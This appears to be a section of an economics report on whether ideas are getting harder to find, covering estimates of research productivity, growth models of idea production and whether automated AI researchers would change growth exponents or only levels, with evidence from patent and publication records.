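Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption, which many later growth models share, in every setting where they could measure both research effort and its results. They measured results as a yearly growth rate, such as that of crop yields. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number. If growth stays at 2 per cent while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

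In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, with slower growth accounting for less than a factor of two. At the average rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A. For chips, this is 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. The table gives the 2017 estimates, with a range where the paper used more than one measure.

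| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 | −6.2 to −3.5 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 | −5.3 to −2.8 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 | −5.8 to −2.7 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
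| Listed companies, over three decades | −14.5% to −4.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | −0.8 to 0.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips have a far lower β, meaning that each step of progress made the next only slightly harder. Productivity still fell quickly because demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept adding researchers.

The company figures help address the concern that Bloom and his co-authors picked unusual fields. The researchers measured each firm's results by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 per cent. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but the fall was nearly as steep when the researchers relaxed this rule.

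Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth, in agriculture and in most other sectors. They object to the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, because it depends on counting ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth in productivity. A commentator on the working paper, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, similarly asked why this should be the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

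The objection is strongest where β lies between 0 and 1, as it does in chips, because the average chip researcher adds more transistors than before. For the whole economy, the choice of units matters less. American productivity roughly tripled over the period, so a 1 per cent gain is about three times as large in absolute terms as it was in the 1930s. Even in absolute terms, the yearly gain per researcher fell more than tenfold.

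Other causes could produce the same fall. Bloom and his co-authors mention that established firms may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without adding much to productivity. They also regard Benjamin Jones's evidence on longer training and larger teams as complementary to their own. Their figures show that φ is well below 1 almost everywhere, but other evidence is needed to identify the cause.

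### The same minds in different fields

The variation in β across fields is perhaps the best evidence that β depends more on the ideas than on the researchers. Corn breeders and chip designers have much the same brains, working lives and access to libraries. If human limits set β, it is hard to see why it would be 0.2 in one field and 7.2 in another.

Estimates of β vary partly because they measure progress in different units. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) recalculates β with different assumptions about researchers' wages and adds estimates for the productivity of whole sectors. In one set of results, β is 3.8 to 6.4 for corn yields but 1.6 to 2.7 for the productivity of American agriculture. A farm can become more productive in many ways that do not raise the yield of an acre of corn, so yields are a narrower measure of progress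 and grow more slowly.

The same set of results allows a fairer comparison, because it includes a β for the chip industry based on productivity. That β is 0.3, against 2.5 for the whole economy, which is also measured by productivity. The gap is still eightfold, so it can't be due only to units.

Fields also differ in how much there is to learn, which could produce different exponents even for identical minds. In Benjamin Jones's model, φ is lower when required knowledge grows more per doubling of A, and a doubling takes far longer in some fields than in others. American crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while chip density doubled more than 20 times between 1971 and 2014. A plant breeder therefore had half a century of new literature to absorb for one doubling, compared with about two years' worth for a chip engineer. Whatever first made a field slow, its slowness alone will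 tend to make the burden per doubling heavy. The spread of β is thus weaker evidence against the absorption view than it seems.

Reversals within a single field may be more informative. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. In drug development, it fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970. A steadily growing burden of knowledge would not produce such rises. New opportunities might, and so might tools or theories that made a field easier to learn. A fixed pool of ideas that researchers gradually exhaust does not explain the rises well either, which is some reason to think that the pool can shift.

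Chips are also a problem for Kortum's model. At κ = 0.2, half of all successful draws would be at least 32 times as good as the best existing chip, but engineers doubled chip density steadily, about every two years. A β of 0.2 is therefore unlikely to describe the tail of a fixed pool of chip designs. It seems more likely that each generation of chips made the next one easier to design, an effect that Kortum's model omits and that would also keep β low.

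### Innovation as mining

In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares innovators to miners. He thinks an innovator mostly speeds up an idea's arrival, because someone else would probably have found something similar later. People tend to see her as creating the idea from nothing, so that the world owes it entirely to her. Karnofsky would give less credit than usual to an inventor far ahead of her time, because if her idea lay unused for decades, others could have found it in the meantime without the world losing anything.

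On this view, researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, much as miners take the accessible ore first, so the remaining ideas are harder to find. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky gives physics as an example. Newton's laws are reasonably accurate in most cases, and the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, is extremely accurate in nearly all. He argues that further physics can therefore bring only smaller improvements in more exotic cases, though he acknowledges that some of these turn out to be important, as they did for the transistor.

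Karnofsky extends the account to art through a different mechanism. Audiences enjoy a work less if it closely resembles one they already know, so every great work narrows the choices of later artists. Past works also supply material, as *Romeo and Juliet* did for *West Side Story*, and the balance between these effects depends on the audience. He notes that film sequels are usually worse than the original, while new versions of software are almost always better, because software has to be useful and need not be original. In technology, as in software, an engineer can keep everything that worked and improve the rest, so fishing out has to come from a shortage of further improvements.

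Karnofsky doubts that reforming culture or institutions would do much to prevent stagnation. He puts more weight on population growth, on giving more people a real chance to become innovators, and on advanced AI, which he thinks could cause an explosion in innovation. In the idea production function, all three raise L, the number of researchers. His position shows that someone can expect AI to speed up research enormously while believing that φ will stay the same.

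His account relies on much the same evidence as the estimates of β, that research effort has grown far faster than results, so it doesn't settle why ideas get harder to find. He guesses that a clone of Beethoven or Shakespeare born today would not reach the same stature. But an economist who blamed the burden of knowledge would expect the same of a clone of Newton, who would have to spend years learning what physicists have found since. The two accounts would make different predictions only if the clone knew all of modern physics without having to learn it, which is roughly the position of an automated researcher.

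### Combining old ideas

Ideas can become raw material for other ideas, unlike the ore in a mine, which is fixed in amount. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models all new ideas as combinations of existing ones, just as a research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties.

In Weitzman's model, innovators combine ideas in pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea. When 50 ideas exist, a new one can form 50 pairs, which yield half a useful idea on average, so chains of discovery tend to die out. When 1,000 exist, a new one leads to ten more on average, and each of those leads to more than ten others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial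 innovation, cites Weitzman's remark that this pattern of slow growth followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation quite well.

The explosion can't last, because somebody has to develop and test each pair of ideas. Weitzman concluded that people's capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones limits growth. Once there are more pairs than people can test, adding to the stock of ideas doesn't increase the number of tests. If the success rate is constant, a fixed number of researchers then finds the same number of new ideas every year, so φ is 0 when A counts ideas.

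In this model, machines that test 1,000 times as many pairs find 1,000 times as many useful ideas each year, which is a level effect. If they were fast enough to clear the whole backlog, the number of possible pairs would again become the limit, and each discovery would speed up the next until the backlog returned. Because possible ideas are already abundant, machines that only read past research would contribute little unless they could tell from past results which pairs were worth testing.

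### Recipes and thin tails

Charles Jones combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. He was uncomfortable that Kortum needed to assume that the quality of ideas follows a power law, which has an unusually thick tail. He asked what would happen under a more ordinary distribution, such as the normal curve, where excellent ideas are much rarer. If researchers make an exponentially growing number of draws from a distribution with a thin exponential tail, the best idea improves by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

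Jones (2023), in the published version of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that combination can make up for the thin tail. In his model, ideas are recipes, and N ingredients make 2^N recipes, the same count Agrawal and colleagues use. With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to N. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about 1,000 to about a million and doubles the quality of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does A.

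The argument from combination removes the need for a power law, but growth still depends on the tail of the distribution of undiscovered ideas. Jones found that with a normal distribution, A grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. With the thicker tail of a lognormal distribution, growth accelerates without limit. With the thinner tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, A rises only linearly.

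Jones also doubts that the underlying distribution has to shift over time. All past and future technologies can belong to one fixed set, and an apparent shift may only reflect the order in which people find them. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors.

The two models differ on how many valuable new ideas steady growth requires. With Kortum's thick tail, each success is a large percentage improvement, so a constant number a year is enough, whereas with Jones's thin tail improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Jones reports that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours his version. Kortum had found a flat count by excluding inventions patented first abroad, because his model described an economy that gets all its technology from its own research. Counts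 of patents and papers can also rise because the standards for granting or publishing them have fallen, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Jones describes how researchers add ingredients with an equation like the standard one. The number of ingredients they evaluate each year is proportional to R^λ × N^ψ, where R is the number of researchers and ψ (psi) measures whether ingredients already evaluated make the next one easier or harder. If τ (tau) is the thinness of the tail, 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal curve, A is proportional to N^(1/τ), and the exponent on A works out as

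φ = 1 − τ × (1 − ψ)

Only τ describes the ideas themselves, while ψ measures how well researchers learn from what they have already evaluated, and Jones allows it to be positive or negative. With a normal curve and ψ = 0, φ is −1. If ψ rose to 0.5, φ would rise to 0 and the steady growth rate would double, even though the pool of ideas had not changed.

Evaluating an ingredient means learning the quality of every recipe that contains it. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 recipes, and the 101st adds about 10^30. A machine that tested a billion recipes a second would need about 40 trillion years to test those added by the 101st. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, testing a thousand times as many recipes would, on its own, cover only ten more ingredients, which would improve the best recipe by 10 per cent if researchers had already evaluated 100. In Kortum's model with κ = 3, the same increase in draws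 makes A ten times as high.

Exponential growth in this model therefore requires researchers to judge most recipes without trying them. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it, along with every more elaborate dessert that makes the same mistake. A researcher who understood why past combinations had failed could likewise rule out vast numbers of new ones. An automated researcher would raise ψ, and therefore φ, if it could do this better with every addition to the literature, but not if it could only test combinations faster.

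## The view that wider reading gives a gain without changing the exponent

The remaining ideas may be harder to find and the literature may also take longer to learn, in which case an automated researcher could ease the second problem without easing the first. Even that relief might not last, because in several models from 2026 another limit takes over once reading gets easier. On this third view, machines that read more widely than people would produce more ideas, possibly far more, but φ would settle close to its original value.

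### Splitting the difficulty exponent

The algebra here and under the next heading is original working rather than a published result, and its numbers are invented. Write the difficulty exponent as a sum:

β = f + b

Here f stands for fishing out and b for the burden of learning. f is the value β would have for a researcher who could use everything already known, and b is what limited learning adds. In the access model of Agrawal and colleagues, with fishing out added, b equals 1 − a. In Benjamin Jones's model, f is 1 − h and b is v(d − 1/c). Steady growth becomes

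g = λn / (f + b)

Suppose λ = 1, the research workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, f is 1.5 and b is 0.5. Then φ is −1 and knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year. A machine that removed b entirely would leave β at 1.5, raise φ to −0.5 and lift growth to 1.33 per cent. Over a century, knowledge would grow 3.8-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Returns would still diminish, because each doubling of knowledge would cut output per researcher by 29 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

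The gain from reading everything depends on how β divides between the two parts. All three rows of the table start from a β of 2.

| f | b | Growth with the burden | Growth without it | φ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.33% | −0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.11% | −0.8 |

The first row is close to the absorption view, and the last is close to the view that ideas themselves get harder to find. Productivity figures can't separate the burden from fishing out, so any estimate of b has to come from evidence on how researchers learn and work. The third view, that a machine won't keep b at zero, is compatible with any row.

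### When the burden of learning comes back

Suppose a machine can use at most R units of knowledge when it works on a problem. While the world's stock of knowledge, A, is smaller than R, the machine uses all of it, so the access exponent a is 1 and b is zero. Once A exceeds R, new discoveries no longer increase the amount of knowledge the machine can use, and b is no longer zero.

Capacity might grow too. Let R be R₀ × A^ρ, where R₀ is a constant and ρ (rho) measures how well capacity keeps up with knowledge. If knowledge grows by 8 per cent a year and capacity by 4 per cent, ρ is 0.5. The machine uses A or R, whichever is smaller, so in the long run

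a = the smaller of 1 and ρ

and b is 1 − ρ whenever ρ is below 1. The table compares a human researcher with three machines. The last row assumes that researchers of the kind in that column do all the research, that their number grows by 2 per cent a year, and that f is 1.5.

| Stock of knowledge | Units a person can use (a = 0.5) | Machine with capacity fixed at 1 million (ρ = 0) | Machine with capacity 1,000 × A^0.5 (ρ = 0.5) | Machine whose capacity keeps pace (ρ = 1) |
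|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Long-run growth per year | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.33% |

Until the stock reaches a million units, all three machines use all of it and have a φ of −0.5. After that, the machine with ρ = 0.5 can always use 1,000 times as much as a person. This is a large level effect with the human exponent, exactly as the third view describes. The machine with fixed capacity does worse, since its lead over people peaks at 1,000-fold and falls to tenfold by the last row. (If human capacity were also fixed, the lead would stop growing but would not shrink.) Developers would presumably build a larger machine well before then, which amounts to raising ρ.

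The third view therefore holds only if reading capacity grows more slowly than knowledge for a long time. Computing power has grown much faster than any literature, which counts against this view. But R covers only what a machine can apply to a problem, and a system may be able to process a text without being able to use it.

A machine might also have so much spare capacity that the limit would hardly matter for decades. A literature that grows by 8 per cent a year takes 60 years to grow a hundredfold. AI might shorten that time, because AI tools add to a literature as well as making it easier to search, as Agrawal and colleagues point out in *AI in Science*. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI tools published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. If AI caused the whole difference and every scientist made the same one-off jump, the hundredfold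 rise would take about 46 years. Many of the extra papers might add little to knowledge, in which case a machine would have to read more to learn the same amount.

### Too much for the brain to consider

Reading may stop being the obstacle, but people may then have more material than they can think about. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides research into two stages. AI first condenses the existing stock of knowledge into a smaller body of refined knowledge, which people then recombine into new technologies. The amount of refined knowledge equals the stock divided by the level of AI technology, so better AI leaves people with less to take in.

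A researcher's productivity first rises with x, because she has more to combine, and then falls, because the material overloads her. If u is the natural logarithm of x relative to some reference amount,

Research productivity = constant × e^(pu − qu²)

where p is the strength of the help and q the strength of the overload (the paper writes them a and b). Take p = 2 and q = 1. With 2.7 times the reference amount, the researcher is at her best and 2.7 times as productive. With 7.4 times the amount she is back where she started, and with 20 times she produces a twentieth as much.

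If AI stopped improving, x would keep growing with the stock of knowledge, and researchers would move down the far side of this curve. Growth can be steady only if AI improves fast enough to hold x constant. Mi and colleagues assume that the stock of knowledge grows ν (nu) times as fast as income per person and that AI improves at a constant rate m. If x is constant, income per person then grows steadily at m/ν. With ν = 1, AI that improves by 2 per cent a year raises income per person by 2 per cent a year, even if the number of researchers stays the same. A one-off improvement in AI only moves the economy to a higher path, whereas AI that keeps improving produces the same result as Romer's φ of 1. This is much the same condition as ρ = 1.

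The model does not include fishing out, so nothing holds growth back once AI controls the overload. If f were 1.5, as in the earlier example, and x did not change, φ would still be −0.5.

Condensing a literature also loses useful information. Engineers first designed grooved surfaces for space shuttle runways, and road builders later used them to improve grip on highways. An AI tool specialised in one industry might have discarded that information as irrelevant. Mi and colleagues find that such losses create a middle range of x, which they call the AI trap, where faster progress in AI makes each researcher less productive. Researchers in this range would still benefit from more refined knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves each of them with less of it. Income still grows faster than before, but this requires a larger share of workers in research.

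These results depend on the assumption that only the human brain can create new ideas. Mi and colleagues cite several scholars who doubt that machines can, but add in their conclusion that AI may come to help with creative thinking too. If machines did both stages, the curve would no longer describe the one doing the thinking, and someone would have to show that too much material harms machines in a similar way. The loss from filtering could remain even without human researchers, since it arises whenever one system chooses what another sees.

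### Distant ideas that firms leave alone

An AI system that can read every field makes it possible to combine ideas from very different ones, but firms may not find this worth doing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combinations of more distant ideas fail more often but yield larger advances when they succeed. A firm that succeeds earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces its product.

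AI does a share α (alpha) of research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. In the simulations, the success rate falls with distance D as e^(−D/(1+2α)). Moving from no automation to nearly full automation makes success about 1.9 times as frequent at a distance of 1 and 3.8 times as frequent at a distance of 2. That alone would draw firms towards more distant ideas.

But AI also helps rivals. Research becomes cheaper and faster, more firms enter, and each monopoly lasts for less time. A distant combination shortens the finder's monopoly further, because it gives others more possibilities to follow up. Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of econophysics, which began when researchers applied the methods of physics to financial markets and which then offered new combinations of its own.

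In the main simulation, firms choose more distant ideas as automation rises, until AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks, and then choose closer ones. Knowledge growth keeps speeding up throughout, because more frequent innovations make up for smaller ones. A second simulation uses larger rewards for distance, more follow-up research and less crowding. Distance then peaks when AI does only about 25 per cent of the tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70 per cent, after which further automation slows it. The settings are illustrative and the turning point for distance differs widely between them, so the model gives little indication of when the reversal would come.

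The reversal depends on distant combinations opening up more follow-up research than close ones. If they don't, firms choose ever more distant ideas as automation rises. The model also assumes φ = 1, because each success raises knowledge by the same percentage and successes don't become rarer as knowledge accumulates. AI can therefore change the growth rate but not the exponent. The same is true of *AI in Science*, so neither model is independent evidence that the exponent would stay the same.

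This limit would remain under full automation as long as the automated researchers worked for competing firms, and in the simulations it tightens as AI takes over more of the work. It would weaken if one developer had no rivals, or if longer patents gave innovators more time to profit from ambitious work. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms choose ideas that are closer together than would be best for society if each discovery raises knowledge by less than about 172 per cent, which seems a safe assumption.

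As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise them, Joshua Gans's models have scientists using moderately capable AI to fill in well-understood areas and turning to more novel work only when AI becomes highly capable. In these models, the novel work spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth. Bazzichi and colleagues instead expect firms to retreat from novel work when AI becomes highly capable. We would need data on what firms actually do to choose between the two views.

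Competition may already explain part of the measured β, in which case f + b leaves something out. Mi and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturing by Ando, Bessen and Wang, who found that research had become better at generating productive ideas. They attributed slower productivity growth to rivalry between firms and to technology going out of date, and wider reading would not help with either.

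### Judgement as the remaining bottleneck

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues move the limit to human judgement. With S for the number of scientists, their production function is

New ideas per year = ω × S × A

so φ is 1 by assumption. The term ω (omega) is the product of four productivities, for finding a question, generating an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. AI can raise any of the four, and a lasting rise in ω would permanently raise the growth rate, as extra researchers do in Romer's model. The access exponent from their earlier model has disappeared, and a team can now draw on all A existing ideas.

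They say openly that they made strong assumptions to get an equation proportional to A. One of them matters here. In the idea stage, the probability that a team finds an idea worth pursuing is 1 − e^(−wA), where w measures how well the team picks promising combinations. Agrawal and colleagues replace this with wA, which is nearly the same number when the probability is small. When it isn't small, the exact formula behaves differently:

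| wA | Approximate probability | Exact probability | Exponent on A in the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 (impossible) | 0.993 | 0.03 |

A team that finds a good idea almost every time gains very little from a larger stock of knowledge. If AI raised w a hundredfold, a team could move from the first row to the second, and its exponent would fall even as its output rose. The pace of research would then depend on how fast the team could find questions and run tests. The exact formula thus fits the third view better than the approximation does. Agrawal and colleagues derive this formula but don't pursue it in this direction.

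They expect judgement to slow progress because a scientist has to choose which of a vast number of combinations deserve attention, and then decide whether an explanation is good enough. One of their examples is metal-organic frameworks, porous materials made from metal ions and organic molecules. Richard Robson conceived them partly by analogy with the structure of diamond, and his idea opened up a huge range of possible designs. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech later used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that screens such designs for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the chosen candidates would bind the gas well, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had never meant to identify final materials.

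Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement will stay hard for AI for about ten years, though they don't rule out that machines will eventually match people. They illustrate this with the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out a rule from two or three examples. When they finished the chapter, the best system had solved 54.2 per cent of the second version, against 60 per cent for an individual person, and they expected some gap to persist across the range of human judgement. But AI systems had scored only in the low single digits when that version came out in 2025. Although puzzles are a poor substitute for scientific judgement, ten years looks like a long time for judgement to stay hard after so fast a rise.

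Full automation would remove this limit by definition, because the machines would supply the judgement. Testing might still be slow, since clinical trials take years whoever designs the drug, and somebody has to make each new material before anyone can measure it. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by Charles Jones for an economy in which the slowest tasks limit total output. In that calculation, even infinite automation of all cognitive labour, roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 per cent. This would be a level effect, and a modest one for so extreme an assumption.

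### A shared stock that shrinks

In the idea production function, the stock of knowledge can grow but never shrink. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers what happens if people who rely on AI stop adding to that stock. A machine might then be able to use all of a shrinking stock.

Good decisions in their model require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, gives the example of an investor who needs to know how shares and government bonds behave, but also how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at the same time, and their learning adds to the stock of general knowledge.

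*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, uses the example of a doctor. By working through a difficult diagnosis, she learns about her patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. She makes all the effort herself, but most of the benefit of adding to medical knowledge goes to other people, so doctors would make too little effort even without AI.

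When an AI agent gives a doctor the answer about a patient, she makes less effort, and medicine learns less from her cases. General knowledge makes effort more rewarding, so as the stock of it shrinks, she has even less reason to try. If people cut back their effort sharply when AI meets their immediate needs, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, this continues until general knowledge disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues say people would still receive good personal advice at that point. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* argues that the advice would get worse too, because the AI draws on the same shrinking stock.

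People in the model are therefore often best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better sharing and pooling of what people learn always helps. The Stone Center reports that the analysis leads to a two-step policy of a moratorium on AI agents until general knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

φ plays no part in any of this, but the loss could cancel a gain in access. In the earlier example, raising the access exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 let a researcher use 251 units from a stock of 10,000 instead of 100. If the stock shrank to about 2,150 units, she would be back to 100. The loss would have to be nearly four-fifths of everything known, so in research, at least, a partial erosion would probably leave better access ahead.

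The collapse also requires people to respond strongly, and the model makes collapse easier by simplifying society. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's society consists of identical cohorts, each making one choice of effort per period, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. Robbins argues that adding an older generation would change the main results about stability. This objection seems reasonable for science, where older researchers train younger ones and many people study things that no employer asked them to. Such people would keep adding to the stock of knowledge even when an AI could answer their immediate questions.

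Whether the problem would persist under full automation depends on what happens to the machines' findings. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI gives advice and adds nothing to general knowledge, which may be fair for an assistant but not for an automated researcher that publishes its results. Such a researcher would add to the stock of general knowledge directly, so the stock would no longer depend on human effort. If developers kept the findings private, however, the public stock could still stagnate or shrink while each company's own stock grew. Agrawal and colleagues, who apply the model to science, also warn that if AI displaces the effort of forming explanations, scientists could become unable to understand even fragments of the machines' findings.

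## What human researchers show about the cost of learning and the value of access

How much an automated researcher would gain by escaping limits on learning depends on b, the part of the difficulty exponent due to those limits. Records of researchers' careers give only indirect evidence about b. They show whether people are training for longer, specializing more narrowly and relying more on one another, as they would if the burden of knowledge were growing.

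### Inventors in the patent records

Benjamin Jones tested his theory on 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. Because the patents list their inventors, he could follow each person from one patent to the next. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35 per cent, from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. Teams grew in all 36 of the technological categories he compared, though about seven times as fast in organic compounds as in clothing and textiles.

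Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors who worked alone switched between the patent office's 414 technology classes from one patent to the next. He left out teams because a narrow specialist with varied colleagues may turn up in many classes. People who wait longer between patents are more likely to change class, and only short waits are visible near the end of the data, which alone would make later inventors look more specialised. He therefore kept only pairs of applications no more than three years apart. Inventors in this sample changed class about 54 per cent of the time, and the rate fell by roughly three percentage points a decade. It fell in 34 of the 36 categories, and the fall was statistically significant in 20 of them.

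Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones used a program that looked up names and postcodes on a public website of birth dates. It found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. Among people who first patented after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

The evidence on age is weaker than the rest. The sample covers only 7.5 per cent of American inventors, and it leans towards people who had at some point worked independently, because postcodes appear only on patents that the inventor had not yet assigned to an employer or anyone else. The baby boom may also have contributed to the rise in average age. The larger birth cohorts were at the younger end of the 25-to-35 age window in 1985 and at the older end by 1999, which would raise the average a little even if nobody trained for longer. But a fixed window also limits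 how far the average can rise, so the true trend could be steeper.

Nobel prizewinners show a similar change over a much longer period. Jones found that the age at which they did their prize-winning work rose by 5.8 years per century, and the age at which they earned their highest degree rose by 4.1 years. Longer training may therefore explain much of the delay.

### Deeper fields and narrower people

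Jones also compared fields. He measured the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents in its citation tree, meaning those it cited, those they cited, and so on. Inventors with larger trees worked in larger teams, and among the very largest trees, an increase of one standard deviation in size was associated with about one more team member. Lone inventors with large trees were also less likely to change patent class. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, against 1.41 for amusement devices.

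The link between team size and depth became stronger when Jones controlled for the number of patents each team cited directly. This suggests that larger teams don't have larger trees only because more people suggest things to cite.

Inventors' age at first patent hardly varied by field. It was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology, and a one-standard-deviation increase in depth added at most 0.1 years. Jones's model predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that degree courses take about the same time across subjects.

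Jones puts more weight on the combination of trends. If the distance to the frontier were constant, people who trained for longer should end up with broader knowledge, yet inventors were training for longer and becoming narrower. This is good evidence that the burden is growing, but how much harm it does is less clear, because specialisation can also be a benefit. As the number of researchers grows, each can concentrate on what she does best, so some narrowing would occur even if there were no more to learn.

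### From narrower researchers to an exponent

These trends allow a rough estimate of b, but the calculation is this report's own, and it depends on how strongly breadth affects a researcher's output (v), which Jones didn't estimate. His formula, b = v(d − 1/c), amounts to v times the yearly fall in breadth, divided by the yearly growth of productivity.

In the model, team size is the inverse of breadth, so the rise from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors over 24 years implies that breadth fell by about 1.2 per cent a year. If class-switching is proportional to breadth, its decline implies that breadth fell by about 0.6 per cent a year. The table uses productivity growth of 1 per cent a year.

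| v | Output of a researcher who doubles her breadth | b implied by team size | b implied by class-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 times as high | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.4 | 5.3 times as high | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Charles Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy. If v is 0.5, the burden accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of that, so a machine that escaped it entirely would raise φ from −2 to between −1.7 and −1.4. For the burden to account for all of β, a researcher who doubled her breadth would have to produce more than five times as many ideas, even on the more generous measure, which seems implausible for most fields.

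Longer training raises b slightly. If the death rate and population growth sum to 3 per cent, as assumed earlier, a rise in training time of 0.66 years a decade adds about 0.2 to b, provided that the count of researchers includes trainees.

These figures could be too high or too low. Teams may have grown partly because communication became easier, in which case b is smaller. The model also assumes that teams lose no time to coordination. If larger teams do, narrow expertise is a greater disadvantage than the table reflects, and b is larger.

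### Mathematics, economics and AI research

Expensive laboratories can force scientists to work in large teams regardless of what they know. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so it is a useful check. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in one of these journals rose significantly, as did the number of coauthors. So did the number of references in single-author articles, which larger teams can't explain.

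Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, found similar trends in economics over 45 years, and economists also became less likely to change field. They counted the references in researchers' debut articles, so the trend can't come from established scholars with decades of reading.

Any one of these trends could have another cause. More mathematicians now compete for space in ten journals, so a newcomer may take longer to publish there regardless of how much she has to learn. Longer reference lists may reflect stricter editors. The main reason to take the burden of knowledge seriously is that it would explain all the trends at once, but several unrelated changes could also have produced them.

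Brendel's earlier dissertation, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), sorts the ways of coping with the burden of knowledge into three principles: increasing an input, using inputs in parallel, and reducing the problem. Longer training, teamwork and specialisation fit these principles fairly well.

AI research has moved in the same direction as mathematics and economics. Across 5,186 technical papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running journals and conferences, the average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose. They rose faster in 1,422 prominent arXiv preprints from roughly the last decade of that period. These informal counts don't separate researchers' first papers from their later ones or measure age or specialisation.

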